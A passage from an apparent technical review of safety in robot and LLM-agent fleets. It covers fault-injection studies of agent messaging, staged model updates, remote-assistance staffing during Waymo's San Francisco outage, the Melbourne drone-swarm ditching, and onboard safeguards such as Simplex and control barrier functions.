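The experiment used 100 tasks, including shopping on a test website, repairing software and doing office work. Software between the agents deliberately lost, delayed, repeated or altered messages. The main part of the experiment ran each task three times for every combination of three language models, three layouts and seven conditions (six faults and one fault-free condition), for a total of 18,900 runs.

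In the sequential layout, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its findings to a verifier, and the verifier reported to an agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchical layout, one supervisor instructed the worker and judged its findings. The flat layout was the same as the sequential one, except that the worker also sent its findings directly to the deciding agent.

That second path explains most of the result. When a fault destroyed the worker's findings on the way to the verifier, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the other layouts'. When the fault occurred earlier, before the two paths split, the difference was under 1 point. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the worker's findings after the split, where the second path could help. A different mix of faults would have changed the overall success rates, so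 the gap between 53% and 3% shows the value of an undamaged copy more than any general strength of flat teams.

The silent failures are more worrying for robots. The 21% figure is based on the 8,335 failures with complete records, and it varies greatly with the fault.

| Fault | Share of failures with no immediate sign |
|---|---|
| Part of the worker's findings missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
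| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Findings lost or too late | 0% |

An agent usually stops or times out when it receives nothing, but it often carries on when it receives a readable message with part of the content missing. The second path did little to prevent these silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs in the sequential layout and 16.6% in the flat one. Because the flat layout removed many other failures, silent ones made up about half of those that remained.

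*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* ranks the layouts differently. Its experiments put mistakes into the agents' answers instead of damaging the messages, and the hierarchical layout lost the least performance, 5.5%, against 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two. The findings don't really conflict, because the names refer to different designs, and who receives what matters more than the name. In an earlier version of that paper (2024), "flat" means that all agents talk to each other in both directions, and the hierarchical layout has a leader above two agents who also talk to each other. Those two can correct one another, while the hierarchical team in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues had only one worker and one route for its findings.

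### How far the message study applies to robots

Zhou and colleagues mention robot teams run by language models as an emerging use, but they tested only software agents. Their percentages should not go into a robot's risk calculation. The researchers introduced the faults deliberately, so the results don't measure how often messages go wrong. The damage also depended heavily on the task. In the flat layout, altered content led to failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repairs.

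Task success is also a poor measure of safety. A robot that stops because its orders are incomplete has failed its task safely. Conversely, in a smaller test by Zhou and colleagues, flat teams completed every faulted task, yet in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted wrong information along the way. A correct final answer may make up for that in a software agent, but a robot may already have driven into an occupied aisle by then.

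The mechanisms should transfer to robots better than the numbers. A second path helps only if it splits from the first before the point where the fault occurs. Two wireless links carrying the same sensor's position reading offer no protection if that reading is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found the same limit when they added checks that detected bad findings and requested fresh ones. With these checks, all 18 runs in the sequential layout recovered when only the first delivery was faulty, but none of 18 did when the replacement was faulty too.

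The option to look again transfers particularly well to robots. In one set of 110 runs, the agents lost a reading from a web page. They later got another reading in 82 of those runs, 74 of which succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. A robot with its own camera can often look again in a fraction of a second if it has first stopped or slowed down.

Message format also makes a large difference. A conventional fleet manager sends orders with fixed fields, and a robot can reject an order whose speed limit is missing. If a planner sends sentences instead, the robot's software may be unable to tell whether a message is complete. The silent failures are therefore mainly a concern for fleets that coordinate in ordinary language, and those fleets have reason to use fixed fields for anything that affects safety.

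### Several planners instead of one

An operator could remove a single point of failure by giving each robot its own language model and having the models agree on a plan. But if the robots all use copies of the same language model, a request that misleads one may mislead all of them.

Discussion between agents can also spread a mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which several agents debated a problem over multiple rounds. Some tasks involved acting in a world described in text. Failures to reach a good joint decision or to correct an error were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Agents sometimes settled on an answer too early or suppressed a correct minority view. Since all these runs failed, they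 can't show how often debate helps.

In a warehouse, a majority of robots should not be able to overrule a safety objection. If one robot reports a person in aisle 4 and nine report that the aisle is empty, the one robot may be the only one with a clear view. The aisle should stay closed until a new observation resolves the disagreement.

Qin and colleagues compared central and distributed coordination using simulated robots. Their abstract mentions only rival designs that split each robot's software into several agents, but the full paper also includes a central controller. In the main test, four robots with different abilities delivered packages, opened doors and inspected rooms. The researchers ran five scenarios 20 times with each design. The federated design is the one described earlier. In the central design, one coordinator assigns all tasks and handles every failure.

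| Measure | Federated | Central |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, 4 robots | 93% | 94% |
| Tasks completed, 16 robots | 88% | 81% |
| Failures solved by the robot itself or another robot | 89% | 51% |
| Runs in which a person had to step in | 14% | 32% |
| Average time to reassign a task or pass a failure on | 3.0 s | 2.1 s |

With four robots, the two designs completed about the same number of tasks. The advantage in handling failures comes largely from how the researchers built the central design, whose rules send every failure to the coordinator. The coordinator also often gave one robot two tasks at once because it had no information about the robot's schedule, a weakness that a working fleet manager would not normally have. Qin and colleagues designed both sides of the comparison, which they call its most important limitation. The abstract also overstates the effect size for containing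 failures, giving 4.88 when the detailed results give 1.44 against the central design and 0.48 against the fragmented one.

The simulator modelled requests, delays and failures, but not physics, sensor noise or lost messages. Neither design used a language model to plan, so the experiment is evidence about who should handle a failure, not about whether language-model planning should be central or distributed. The federated robots depended heavily on their shared registry of abilities. Without it, task success fell from 95% to 46%, because robots could no longer find a partner to open a door.

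### One well-tested model or several different ones

Operators can limit shared errors by installing different models on different robots, but they must then split the testing budget among the models. Suppose all 50 robots in a warehouse meet the same unusual situation, and a single model that received the whole budget fails with probability 0.1%. If the operator instead installs two models on 25 robots each, and each gets half the testing, suppose each fails with probability 0.2%.

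| Fleet | Chance that any robot fails | Chance that all 50 fail | Average number of failed robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Two models, independent failures | 0.4% | 0.0004% | 0.10 |
| Two models, half of each one's failures shared | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.10 |

If the models fail independently, adding the second almost eliminates the chance of losing the whole fleet, but there are four times as many situations in which some robots fail. If the models share half their failures, that benefit disappears and most of the extra situations remain. Two models trained on the same recordings, or adapted from the same base model, may well share that many. In the experiments described earlier, separately written programs shared far more failures than they would have if they had failed independently.

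Zhou and colleagues found that replacing the language model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second path for findings rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. This is only indirect evidence on the value of using different models, because they replaced the model for the whole team rather than mixing models within it. The faults they tested also affected the messages, which left even a better model with little usable information. Still, an operator with a limited budget might gain more from a second source of information than from a second model.

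Most fleets seem better served by one well-tested model and a simpler safeguard of a different kind on each robot, such as a laser scanner that triggers the brakes without any learned component. A second model makes more sense where losing the whole fleet would be much worse than losing half of it, for example in a hospital where robots deliver medicine. The operator should then test both models on the same recorded situations and count how often they fail together before relying on one to work when the other fails.

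### Sending a new model to the fleet

An update to a shared model can give 50 robots the same new flaw overnight. Nguyen and colleagues list the spread of unsafe knowledge through a fleet as a risk of networking robots. Harmful skills can spread over the network as quickly as useful ones. An attacker who gained control of the shared model or its updates could also affect every robot, so both need strong protection.

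*Staged updates* limit how many robots run a new model before there is evidence that it works. The operator first runs the new model on recorded data, then lets it compute actions on working robots while the old model stays in control. Engineers can then examine the cases where the two models' actions differ. After that, the new model takes control of a few robots, then a larger group, and finally the whole fleet.

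The early stages catch only frequent problems. Suppose a new version causes a dangerous error once in 1,000 robot-hours, and each robot works 20 hours a day. The chance of seeing the error is about 4% with two robots running for a day and about 75% with ten robots running for a week. On the full fleet, the error would occur about once a day. An operator should therefore plan stages in robot-hours instead of days.

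It also matters which robots are updated first. Some errors appear only when updated robots meet each other, for instance if each one waits for the other to pass. Two updated robots at opposite ends of the building might never meet, so it is better to keep the first group in one area. During the rollout, updated robots will also meet robots running the old version. If the old model passes oncoming robots on the right and the new one passes on the left, robots running different versions can collide even if each version is safe by itself. The operator therefore also has to test the two versions together.

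An update to a joint policy can't be rolled out to a few robots at a time, because one network controls the whole cell. A factory with several similar cells can update one of them first. With a single cell, the operator can run the new network in the background without controlling the robots, then let it control them at low speed with nobody inside the fence.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version of the model. Each robot should store that version locally, since a bad update may break the connection needed to download it. The operator should set the trigger for rollback in advance, for example twice the usual number of emergency stops, because people under pressure to finish the day's orders may wait too long. The old version must still work with the current map and message format.

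Restoring the old model does not remove what the faulty one has already produced. Wang and colleagues judged that returning an agent to its earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in something like the plan or the task description, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The warehouse therefore also needs to cancel the tasks and aisle reservations that the faulty version created, then restart the robots as it would after a network outage.

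## What one human team can supervise when many robots need help

Cancelling a faulty model's tasks and restarting 50 robots requires people, and so do many smaller problems, such as a robot that stops because it can't determine whether a plastic sheet in aisle 4 is an obstacle. Fleets usually have far fewer people than robots. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio can work as long as the cars need help at different times.

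### Watching, advising and driving

In *monitoring*, a person watches the status of many robots and steps in if something looks wrong. In *remote assistance*, a person answers a robot's question or suggests what to do, while the robot's software keeps control of its motion. In *direct remote control*, a person steers and brakes one robot from a distance, which takes their full attention.

Waymo's remote agents advise the cars but do not drive them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that draws on answers from seven companies. The report cites research suggesting that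 a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time.

Delay matters less when a stopped car is waiting for advice, but the advice can still be wrong. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous suggestions. Yet the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

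### How many robots one person can manage

*Fan-out* is an estimate of how many robots one person can manage. If a robot can work alone for a time *NT* (neglect time) and each intervention takes a time *IT* (interaction time), then

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot works for 9 minutes between problems and a technician solves each problem in 1 minute. The fan-out is 10, because nine robots can work while the technician helps the tenth. If the technician also needs half a minute to understand each new situation, the fan-out falls to 7.

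The estimate assumes that the robots take turns and that the person never rests, so it is an upper limit. *Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025) cites a simulation of surveillance drones in which one operator could effectively control up to three. Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 cars may be reasonable for a system that seldom needs help, but outsiders can't check this because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff step in.

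### When the requests have one cause

Suppose each of a fleet's 800 robotaxis requests help once every two hours on average, and an agent needs one minute per request. The fleet then makes about 400 requests an hour, and ten agents can answer 600. If the requests are independent, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 3 seconds. The hourly total would usually stay between 360 and 440, so a manager could run the service for years without seeing 600 requests in an hour.

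Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask ten times as often, or once every 12 minutes. With all 800 cars driving, they would make 4,000 requests an hour. The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests, but its only limit is the size of the fleet. It levels off when the cars still driving make requests as fast as the agents answer them. With *c* agents, *T* minutes of driving between requests and *s* minutes per request, this happens when

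cars driving = *cT*/*s*.

For ten agents, this gives 10 × 12/1 = 120 moving cars. The other 680 are stationary, and a car that has driven for 12 minutes waits 67 minutes for an answer. The jam forms quickly, with about 380 cars stopped after 10 minutes and 620 after half an hour.

| Requests per driving car | Agents | Cars driving | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 793 | 7 |
| Ten times normal | 10 | 120 | 680 |
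| Ten times normal | 20 | 240 | 560 |
| Ten times normal | 40 | 480 | 320 |
| Five times normal | 10 | 240 | 560 |
| Five times normal | 20 | 480 | 320 |

Halving the number of questions helps as much as doubling the staff, and a company can probably reduce questions faster than it can add staff. If questions came in at ten times the normal rate, the company would need more than 60 agents to keep the whole fleet moving.

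### The Waymo stoppages in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request confirmation from a remote agent that it should go.

Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. For the first few hours they crossed dark intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. It resumed service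 the next day, except where the power was still out.

The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and people retrieved the car in the rest. SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits that percentage. The stops average nearly two per car across 829 cars, so SFCTA seems to confuse stops with cars when it says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

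Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some retrieved cars were parked out of the way. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings involved no long stop. But a few badly placed cars still did harm. SFCTA reports that at least three hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Fortune (2025) describes five Waymo cars crowding one intersection, where a resident's Uber driver had to swerve between them.

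The surge also slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo, so the people trying to clear the streets had to wait. City officials said one response took almost an hour.

Waymo's cars shared a support team and a rule for dark traffic signals, but each car drove itself and no central controller told them to stop. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. Requests from a few cars add little work for the support team, and the company had not adapted the rule to a much larger fleet. This explanation is Waymo's own, but it is far more specific than anything Apollo Go has published about Wuhan.

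Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its product manager said that cars in such a region would not need to ask for help at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems. It declined to give its ratio of agents to cars in operation or say how long its cars had blocked traffic, although it had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

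Telling cars about the outage is probably the most effective of these changes, because it prevents requests to human agents instead of speeding up the replies. But it also removes a human check when traffic is unusually disorderly. How much this reduces safety depends on how often agents used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo has not published.

The remedy also applies only to power cuts. An earthquake could produce questions about debris, damaged roads and people in the street all at once. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

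### The drone loss at Melbourne's Docklands

A person can supervise hundreds of drones if a script flies them and nothing goes wrong. On 14 July 2023, a pilot and a copilot launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them in the water. The ATSB's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), records no injuries.

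The manufacturer's wind limit for the drones was 8 metres a second. The crew's last ground reading was 7 metres a second, and the pilot knew the wind would be stronger higher up. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up one drone to measure the wind there, but the checklists didn't mention this option and nobody used it. Soon after launch the drones met winds above the limit, and over the harbour the wind reached 18.5 metres a second.

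The ground station displayed these wind speeds in a corner of the screen, but neither pilot knew the readout existed. The operator had given no formal training on the new software version that added it, and it had no alarm. Both pilots said they would have ended the show if they had known the wind was over the limit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the show |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot notices more than 50 drones out of position |
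| 18:31:11 | The script moves the swarm from the launch site towards the harbour |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into one another |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected any |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches all connected drones; the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:15 | Ten drones show autopilot failures |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to cut the motors of a drone that has flown away |
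| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The order to hold position came too late for most of the drones, which sank into the harbour because their motors, already at full power, could not keep them in place. Ordering the whole swarm home would probably have caused collisions, because the drones had no sensors for avoiding each other. The emergency procedure for an autopilot failure was to send the affected drone home, and to fly it back by hand if that didn't work. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time. When the screen showed ten failures, only 15 seconds remained before the ground station began to lose contact with the swarm.

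The better opportunity to intervene was the 29 seconds between the copilot's warning and the swarm's move towards the harbour. The script did not require approval to continue, so the swarm would leave the launch site unless somebody intervened. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. It also flies single drones beforehand to measure the wind and requires two approved pilots at every show.

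The alarms did not identify wind as the cause. The software showed a separate box for each drone with an error, coloured by how the pilot should respond. Up to 397 drones at once reported being too far from their planned positions, but this error was in the least urgent category, which called only for monitoring. A single warning that the wind was over the limit would have been more useful than hundreds of boxes. The ATSB could not determine whether a wind alarm would have worked that night, but recommended that the manufacturer add one.

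The pilot also had little attention to spare. A boat's mast stood in the swarm's way, and moving the show took 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch. Someone familiar with the software could have done it in about five minutes. As in Orlando, a late problem took the place of other checks. The copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot did some of the copilot's work. The harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, and the client and the company's new chief executive were waiting for the show. The pilot answered "terrified" when the copilot read out the last checklist item, which was about the pilot's confidence.

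### What it costs to take one robot away

Human help can also disrupt the rest of a team. Bolarinwa and colleagues simulated teams of four to ten robots doing nuclear decommissioning work, such as mapping radiation and moving barrels. They ran each combination of team size, type of human involvement and task allocation 40 times. In the "collaboration" condition, a simulated operator took over a robot and continued its assigned task. In the "intervention" condition, the operator used the robot for something else, so its assigned task failed and the system had to reassign that task.

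The results below are averages for teams with central task allocation. Each run contained nine requests, of which at most seven could succeed.

| Human involvement | Requests completed, 4 robots | Failed task attempts, 4 robots | Requests completed, 10 robots | Failed task attempts, 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.85 | 9.50 | 6.45 | 6.33 |
| Collaboration | 6.37 | 5.25 | 6.88 | 3.55 |
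| Intervention | 3.85 | 17.90 | 6.20 | 14.18 |

Taking robots away reduced the number of completed requests per run by two for the small team and by only a quarter of a request for the large team. The large team had nearly as many extra failures as the small team, but its other robots could redo the work. A fleet manager can therefore lend out a robot more safely when another robot that can do its work is free.

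The study provides much less evidence on whether human help is good or bad, because the result depends largely on its assumptions. The chance that a task fails is its difficulty plus the robot's accumulated radiation dose, divided by 200. Collaboration cuts the difficulty to a third, so a task with difficulty 60 and a dose of 20 goes from a 40% chance of failure to 20%. Intervention makes the assigned task fail by definition. The simulated operator also never gets tired, confused or overloaded. The paper recommends avoiding intervention where possible, but that advice can't apply to an operator who takes a robot off its task to prevent an injury, because the simulation didn't count any benefit from what the robot did instead.

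### Designing for many requests at once

An alarm system can group messages by type, place and time, and show staff the probable shared cause. Suppose 20 of the 400 hourly requests in the 800-car fleet normally concern dark signals. If these requests are independent, an alert triggered by any ten of them within 5 minutes would give seven or eight false alarms a year. If dark signals caused a tenfold surge in requests, the alert would go off within about 10 seconds. But grouping should not hide unusual cases. At Docklands, the drone that flew away needed a different response from the hundreds that were merely out of position.

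Urgent calls also need their own staff. If the fleet reserves two of its ten agents for emergency services, 96 cars keep moving in the tenfold surge instead of 120. That leaves 24 more cars stationary, but a firefighter's call no longer waits behind hundreds of routine questions.

*Surge staffing* means keeping extra people on call, such as trained supervisors or agents who normally serve another city. They have to be available within minutes, since nearly half the cars in the example stop in the first ten minutes. The company should also decide in advance when to stop sending cars into the affected area. Every car that parks safely before it needs help reduces the maximum length of the queue. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, by which time the queue in the example would have almost reached its limit.

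Staff also need commands for part of a fleet, because ordering one robot at a time is too slow and ordering all of them can be dangerous. In a blacked-out district, for example, an agent might tell every car to pull over unless it has already entered an intersection. Before the command goes out, the screen should show how many robots the agent has selected. At Docklands it would have shown zero, which might have saved the 5 seconds between the two hold orders.

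The order in which robots move matters too. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the support system treats each car as a separate case. A staff member with a map of the whole jam could start with the cars at its edge.

A group command can also turn one person's mistake into a common-cause failure. The wrong advice about the school bus affected one car, but the same mistake in a command to 800 cars could affect all of them. Such a command should cover a limited area, expire soon, and go to a few cars first if the situation allows. Each car must also be able to reject it when its own sensors detect a danger.

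## Safeguards that run on each robot

A robot can reject a dangerous group command only if it can detect the danger without help from the system that sent the command. Each robot should therefore have a minimum set of safeguards that work without the shared controller, the network or the support team. The shared controller may tighten these safeguards, for example by slowing every robot near a spill, but it must not be able to loosen them.

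| Safeguard | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Brakes the robot when a sensor or timer trips | Working brakes and room to stop |
| Speed and force limits | Cap how hard the robot can hit or squeeze someone | Reliable speed and force readings |
| Obstacle detection | Finds people and objects with the robot's own sensors | A clear view |
| Boundary | Keeps the robot inside its permitted area | The robot's position, or a physical mark it can sense |
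| Balance or safe landing | Keeps a humanoid upright, or brings a drone down under control | Power and fast onboard computing |

The scanner's stopping range has to match the robot's speed. With a reaction delay of 0.1 seconds, a warehouse robot driving at 2 metres a second needs 1.2 metres to stop, as calculated earlier, and takes 1.1 seconds to do so. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers almost 1.8 metres in that time, so the scanner has to trigger the stop when the person is about 3 metres away. If the robot drives at 1 metre a second, 1.3 metres is enough. If the fleet manager could raise the speed without also lengthening the stopping range, the robot would stop too late.

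Robots that rely only on abrupt stops will constantly interrupt each other in a busy aisle. The Simplex architecture and control barrier functions are more selective ways to keep a complex controller within safe limits.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, a form of runtime assurance that dates from the 1990s, lets a robot use a controller that nobody can fully check, such as a learned one, without relying on it for safety. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes its three parts. The *advanced controller* does the job well but may make dangerous mistakes. The *baseline controller* only keeps the robot safe, and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The *decision module*, which engineers also verify, chooses which of the two is in control.

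The choice depends on whether the robot is in a *recoverable state*, meaning one from which the baseline controller can keep it safe from then on. A robot moving at 2 metres a second towards a wall half a metre away hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is not recoverable because it needs 1 metre to brake.

Suppose the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, and the robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards a closed door 1.5 metres away. The advanced controller has wrongly identified the door as open and proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.

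1. The decision module predicts the result of the proposed command. After 0.1 seconds the robot would be 1.29 metres from the door at 2.2 metres a second, and would need 1.21 metres to brake. This is still recoverable, so the advanced controller stays in control.
2. At the next check, another 0.1 seconds of acceleration would leave 1.06 metres to the door and a braking distance of 1.44 metres. The decision module rejects the command and switches to the baseline controller.
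3. The baseline controller brakes, and the robot stops 8 centimetres from the door.
4. When someone opens the door, the decision module can return control to the advanced controller.

The rule for switching back should be stricter than the rule for switching away, or control could flip between the two controllers many times a second. Mehmood and colleagues allow the switch back only if the robot would remain safe for the next several time steps, whatever commands it received.

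*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends the Simplex architecture to systems with several components, each of which guarantees certain behaviour as long as its inputs meet stated conditions.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a number *h* that measures a robot's safety margin. It is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. A safety filter based on it allows only commands for which

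d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and *k* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at zero it may not shrink at all. From the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the main controller wanted.

Suppose two robots are 3 metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart, which leaves a margin of 2 metres. The filter limits their closing speed to *k* times the margin, so with *k* = 1 per second the limit is 2 metres a second. It falls to 1 metre a second when they are 2 metres apart, and to 0.1 metres a second when they are 1.1 metres apart. If the robots always approach as fast as the filter permits, the margin falls to 0.74 metres after one second and 0.10 metres after three, but never reaches zero.

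The filter must not demand more braking than the robots can deliver. In this example, the closing speed has to start falling at 2 metres per second squared, or 1 for each robot. With *k* = 3, the filter would permit a closing speed of 6 metres a second, and each robot would then have to brake at 9 metres per second squared, far more than the warehouse robots can manage. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by building the braking distance into the margin:

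*h* = √(4*a*(*d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ)) − *v*,

where *d* is the distance between two robots, *d*ₘᵢₙ the minimum allowed, *v* their closing speed, and *a* the deceleration that each can achieve. For two warehouse robots 3 metres apart, with *a* = 2, the margin is positive as long as they close at less than 4 metres a second. At exactly that speed, if both brake fully, each travels 1 metre and they stop 1 metre apart.

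### Simplex on every robot in a team

The original Simplex design assumes a single controller. Mehmood and colleagues' *Distributed Simplex Architecture* gives every robot its own advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module. Each robot needs only its own state and the positions and speeds of its neighbours.

At each time step, the robot's decision module predicts the robot's safety margin with every neighbour, assuming that the robot executes the command its advanced controller proposes and that each neighbour executes the worst command it could. If any margin could become negative before the next step, the baseline controller takes over. It chooses the command that increases the margins fastest, giving most weight to the smallest ones.

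The safety rule for a pair of robots depends on what both of them do, but they cannot communicate their next moves to each other. The architecture therefore gives each robot half of the pair's limit. If two robots 3 metres apart may close at 2 metres a second, each may approach the other at no more than 1 metre a second. This can be stricter than necessary. For instance, when one robot is standing still, the other could safely approach at the full 2 metres a second.

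The team guarantee follows from these pairwise rules. If both robots in a pair are under baseline control, each satisfies its half of the rule, so the pair satisfies the whole rule. If either is under advanced control, its decision module has already allowed for the worst the other could do. In both cases, a pair in a recoverable state remains in one at the next step. So if every pair starts in a recoverable state, the whole team stays recoverable at every later step.

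The proof requires that all the robots are of the same type, run the architecture and update at the same moment. They must sense their neighbours accurately, and the baseline controller must always have at least one permitted command. In the flocking tests, the sensing range also has to exceed

2*vη* + *v*²/*a* + *d*ₘᵢₙ,

where *v* is the top speed and *η* the time step. For warehouse robots with a top speed of 2 metres a second, a time step of 0.1 seconds and a 1-metre minimum distance, this comes to 3.4 metres. A robot that detects others only after they come round the end of a rack may not have that much.

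Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in three simulated systems. In the first, a flock of robots followed simple rules for staying together, which do not guarantee that the robots avoid collisions. In the second, rovers drove through four rows of waypoints that put them on a collision course. The third was a *microgrid*, a small local power network, in which the safeguard had to keep the voltage within limits.

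| Simulation | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 15 flocking robots, 100 runs of 50 seconds | Some came too close during the first 42 seconds | None came too close; baseline control 3.44% of the time |
| 8 rovers, 60 seconds | Paths chosen to cause conflicts | All kept the minimum distance of 0.15 metres |
| Microgrid, 2 seconds | Voltage passed its safe limit | Voltage stayed within limits |

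With 30 flocking robots, at least two collided in 27 of 100 runs. The baseline controller sometimes had no permitted command, because neighbours on several sides had ruled out every option. This happened in only about 1 in 5,000 of the states under baseline control, so a low average rate of such conflicts is weak evidence of safety. Mehmood and colleagues then made the robots switch to the baseline controller earlier, whenever the range of permitted commands became too narrow. One setting reduced the number of runs with a collision to one and raised the share of time under baseline control from 4.79% to 6.80%. A more cautious setting eliminated collisions and raised that share to 9.38%.

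When the baseline controller ran all the time, the robots avoided collisions by moving out of each other's sensing range, and the flock broke up.

### Tests on real robot teams

The Distributed Simplex Architecture had not run on physical robots when the paper came out, but related filters have since run on small teams. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) programmed five small robots to move in five different ways. One could move in any direction, for example, while another steered like a car and could not reverse. The robots crossed a shared central area at up to 0.3 metres a second, and the more agile ones took larger detours.

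Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, repeated this kind of crossing with five robots. Two collided when they ran only a barrier filter, but all five reached their goals when an additional filter preserved a way to stop. The comparison shows that a barrier filter can fail on real machines, but it gives little evidence of how often. A collision at 0.3 metres a second is also mild.

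In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) tested barrier filters on three different uncrewed vessels that shared the water with a human-controlled boat. They report that the filter coped with uncooperative steering by the human, and that the safest and most efficient combination was the filter together with software that follows the maritime collision rules. This makes sense because the rules settle most encounters early and the filter handles emergencies that the rules fail to prevent.

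### Wrong positions and late data

A filter on the robot offers little independent protection if its input comes from the shared system, as when software computes a geofence from the same wrong origin as the flight paths. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) instead build a map of nearby obstacles from the robot's own sensor readings. One filter plans a safe path through the map, and a second corrects each speed command just before the robot carries it out. They tested this on several types of legged robot. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a single demonstration in which a delivery robot avoided a pedestrian using only onboard sensors and computing. Neither method depends on a shared position estimate, but robots with identical sensors and software can still all miss the same hazards.

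Robots often learn their neighbours' positions by radio, and the data can be out of date when it arrives. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to 100 drones that take turns on one radio channel. If each turn lasts 5 milliseconds, a round with 100 drones takes half a second, so a drone's latest reading of a neighbour can be that old.

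The filter kept drones 0.7 metres apart, and a collision occurred at 0.3 metres, which left 0.4 metres for errors. Two drones closing at speed *v* use up this allowance in 0.4/*v* seconds, or 0.1 seconds at 4 metres a second. In the simulations, collisions began when a round took longer than 175 milliseconds with 25 drones, or 125 milliseconds with 100. When each measurement error lasted a whole round, as it would on a real receiver, the limit for 100 drones fell to between 75 and 100 milliseconds, so each drone's turn would have to last 1 millisecond or less.

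Increasing the safety distance made collisions more frequent in a bottleneck, probably because drones crowding towards a gate 2.3 metres wide cannot all keep a larger distance. When they cannot, this filter relaxes the distance rule just enough to find a command, because it has no emergency stop.

A simple prediction of each neighbour's current position, based on the last few readings, worked better and let the swarm tolerate rounds 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. When rounds were already short enough, prediction errors added collisions, so a drone should use prediction only when the data is old enough to need it. Real drones would probably need fresher data because, unlike the simulated ones, they can't change speed instantly.

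Old data did much less harm to routing. It reduced the number of drones getting through by at most a tenth, because routing used the crowd's average density rather than each neighbour's exact position. A fleet with limited radio capacity should therefore prioritize the data its collision filters need.

### Neighbours that do not run the filter

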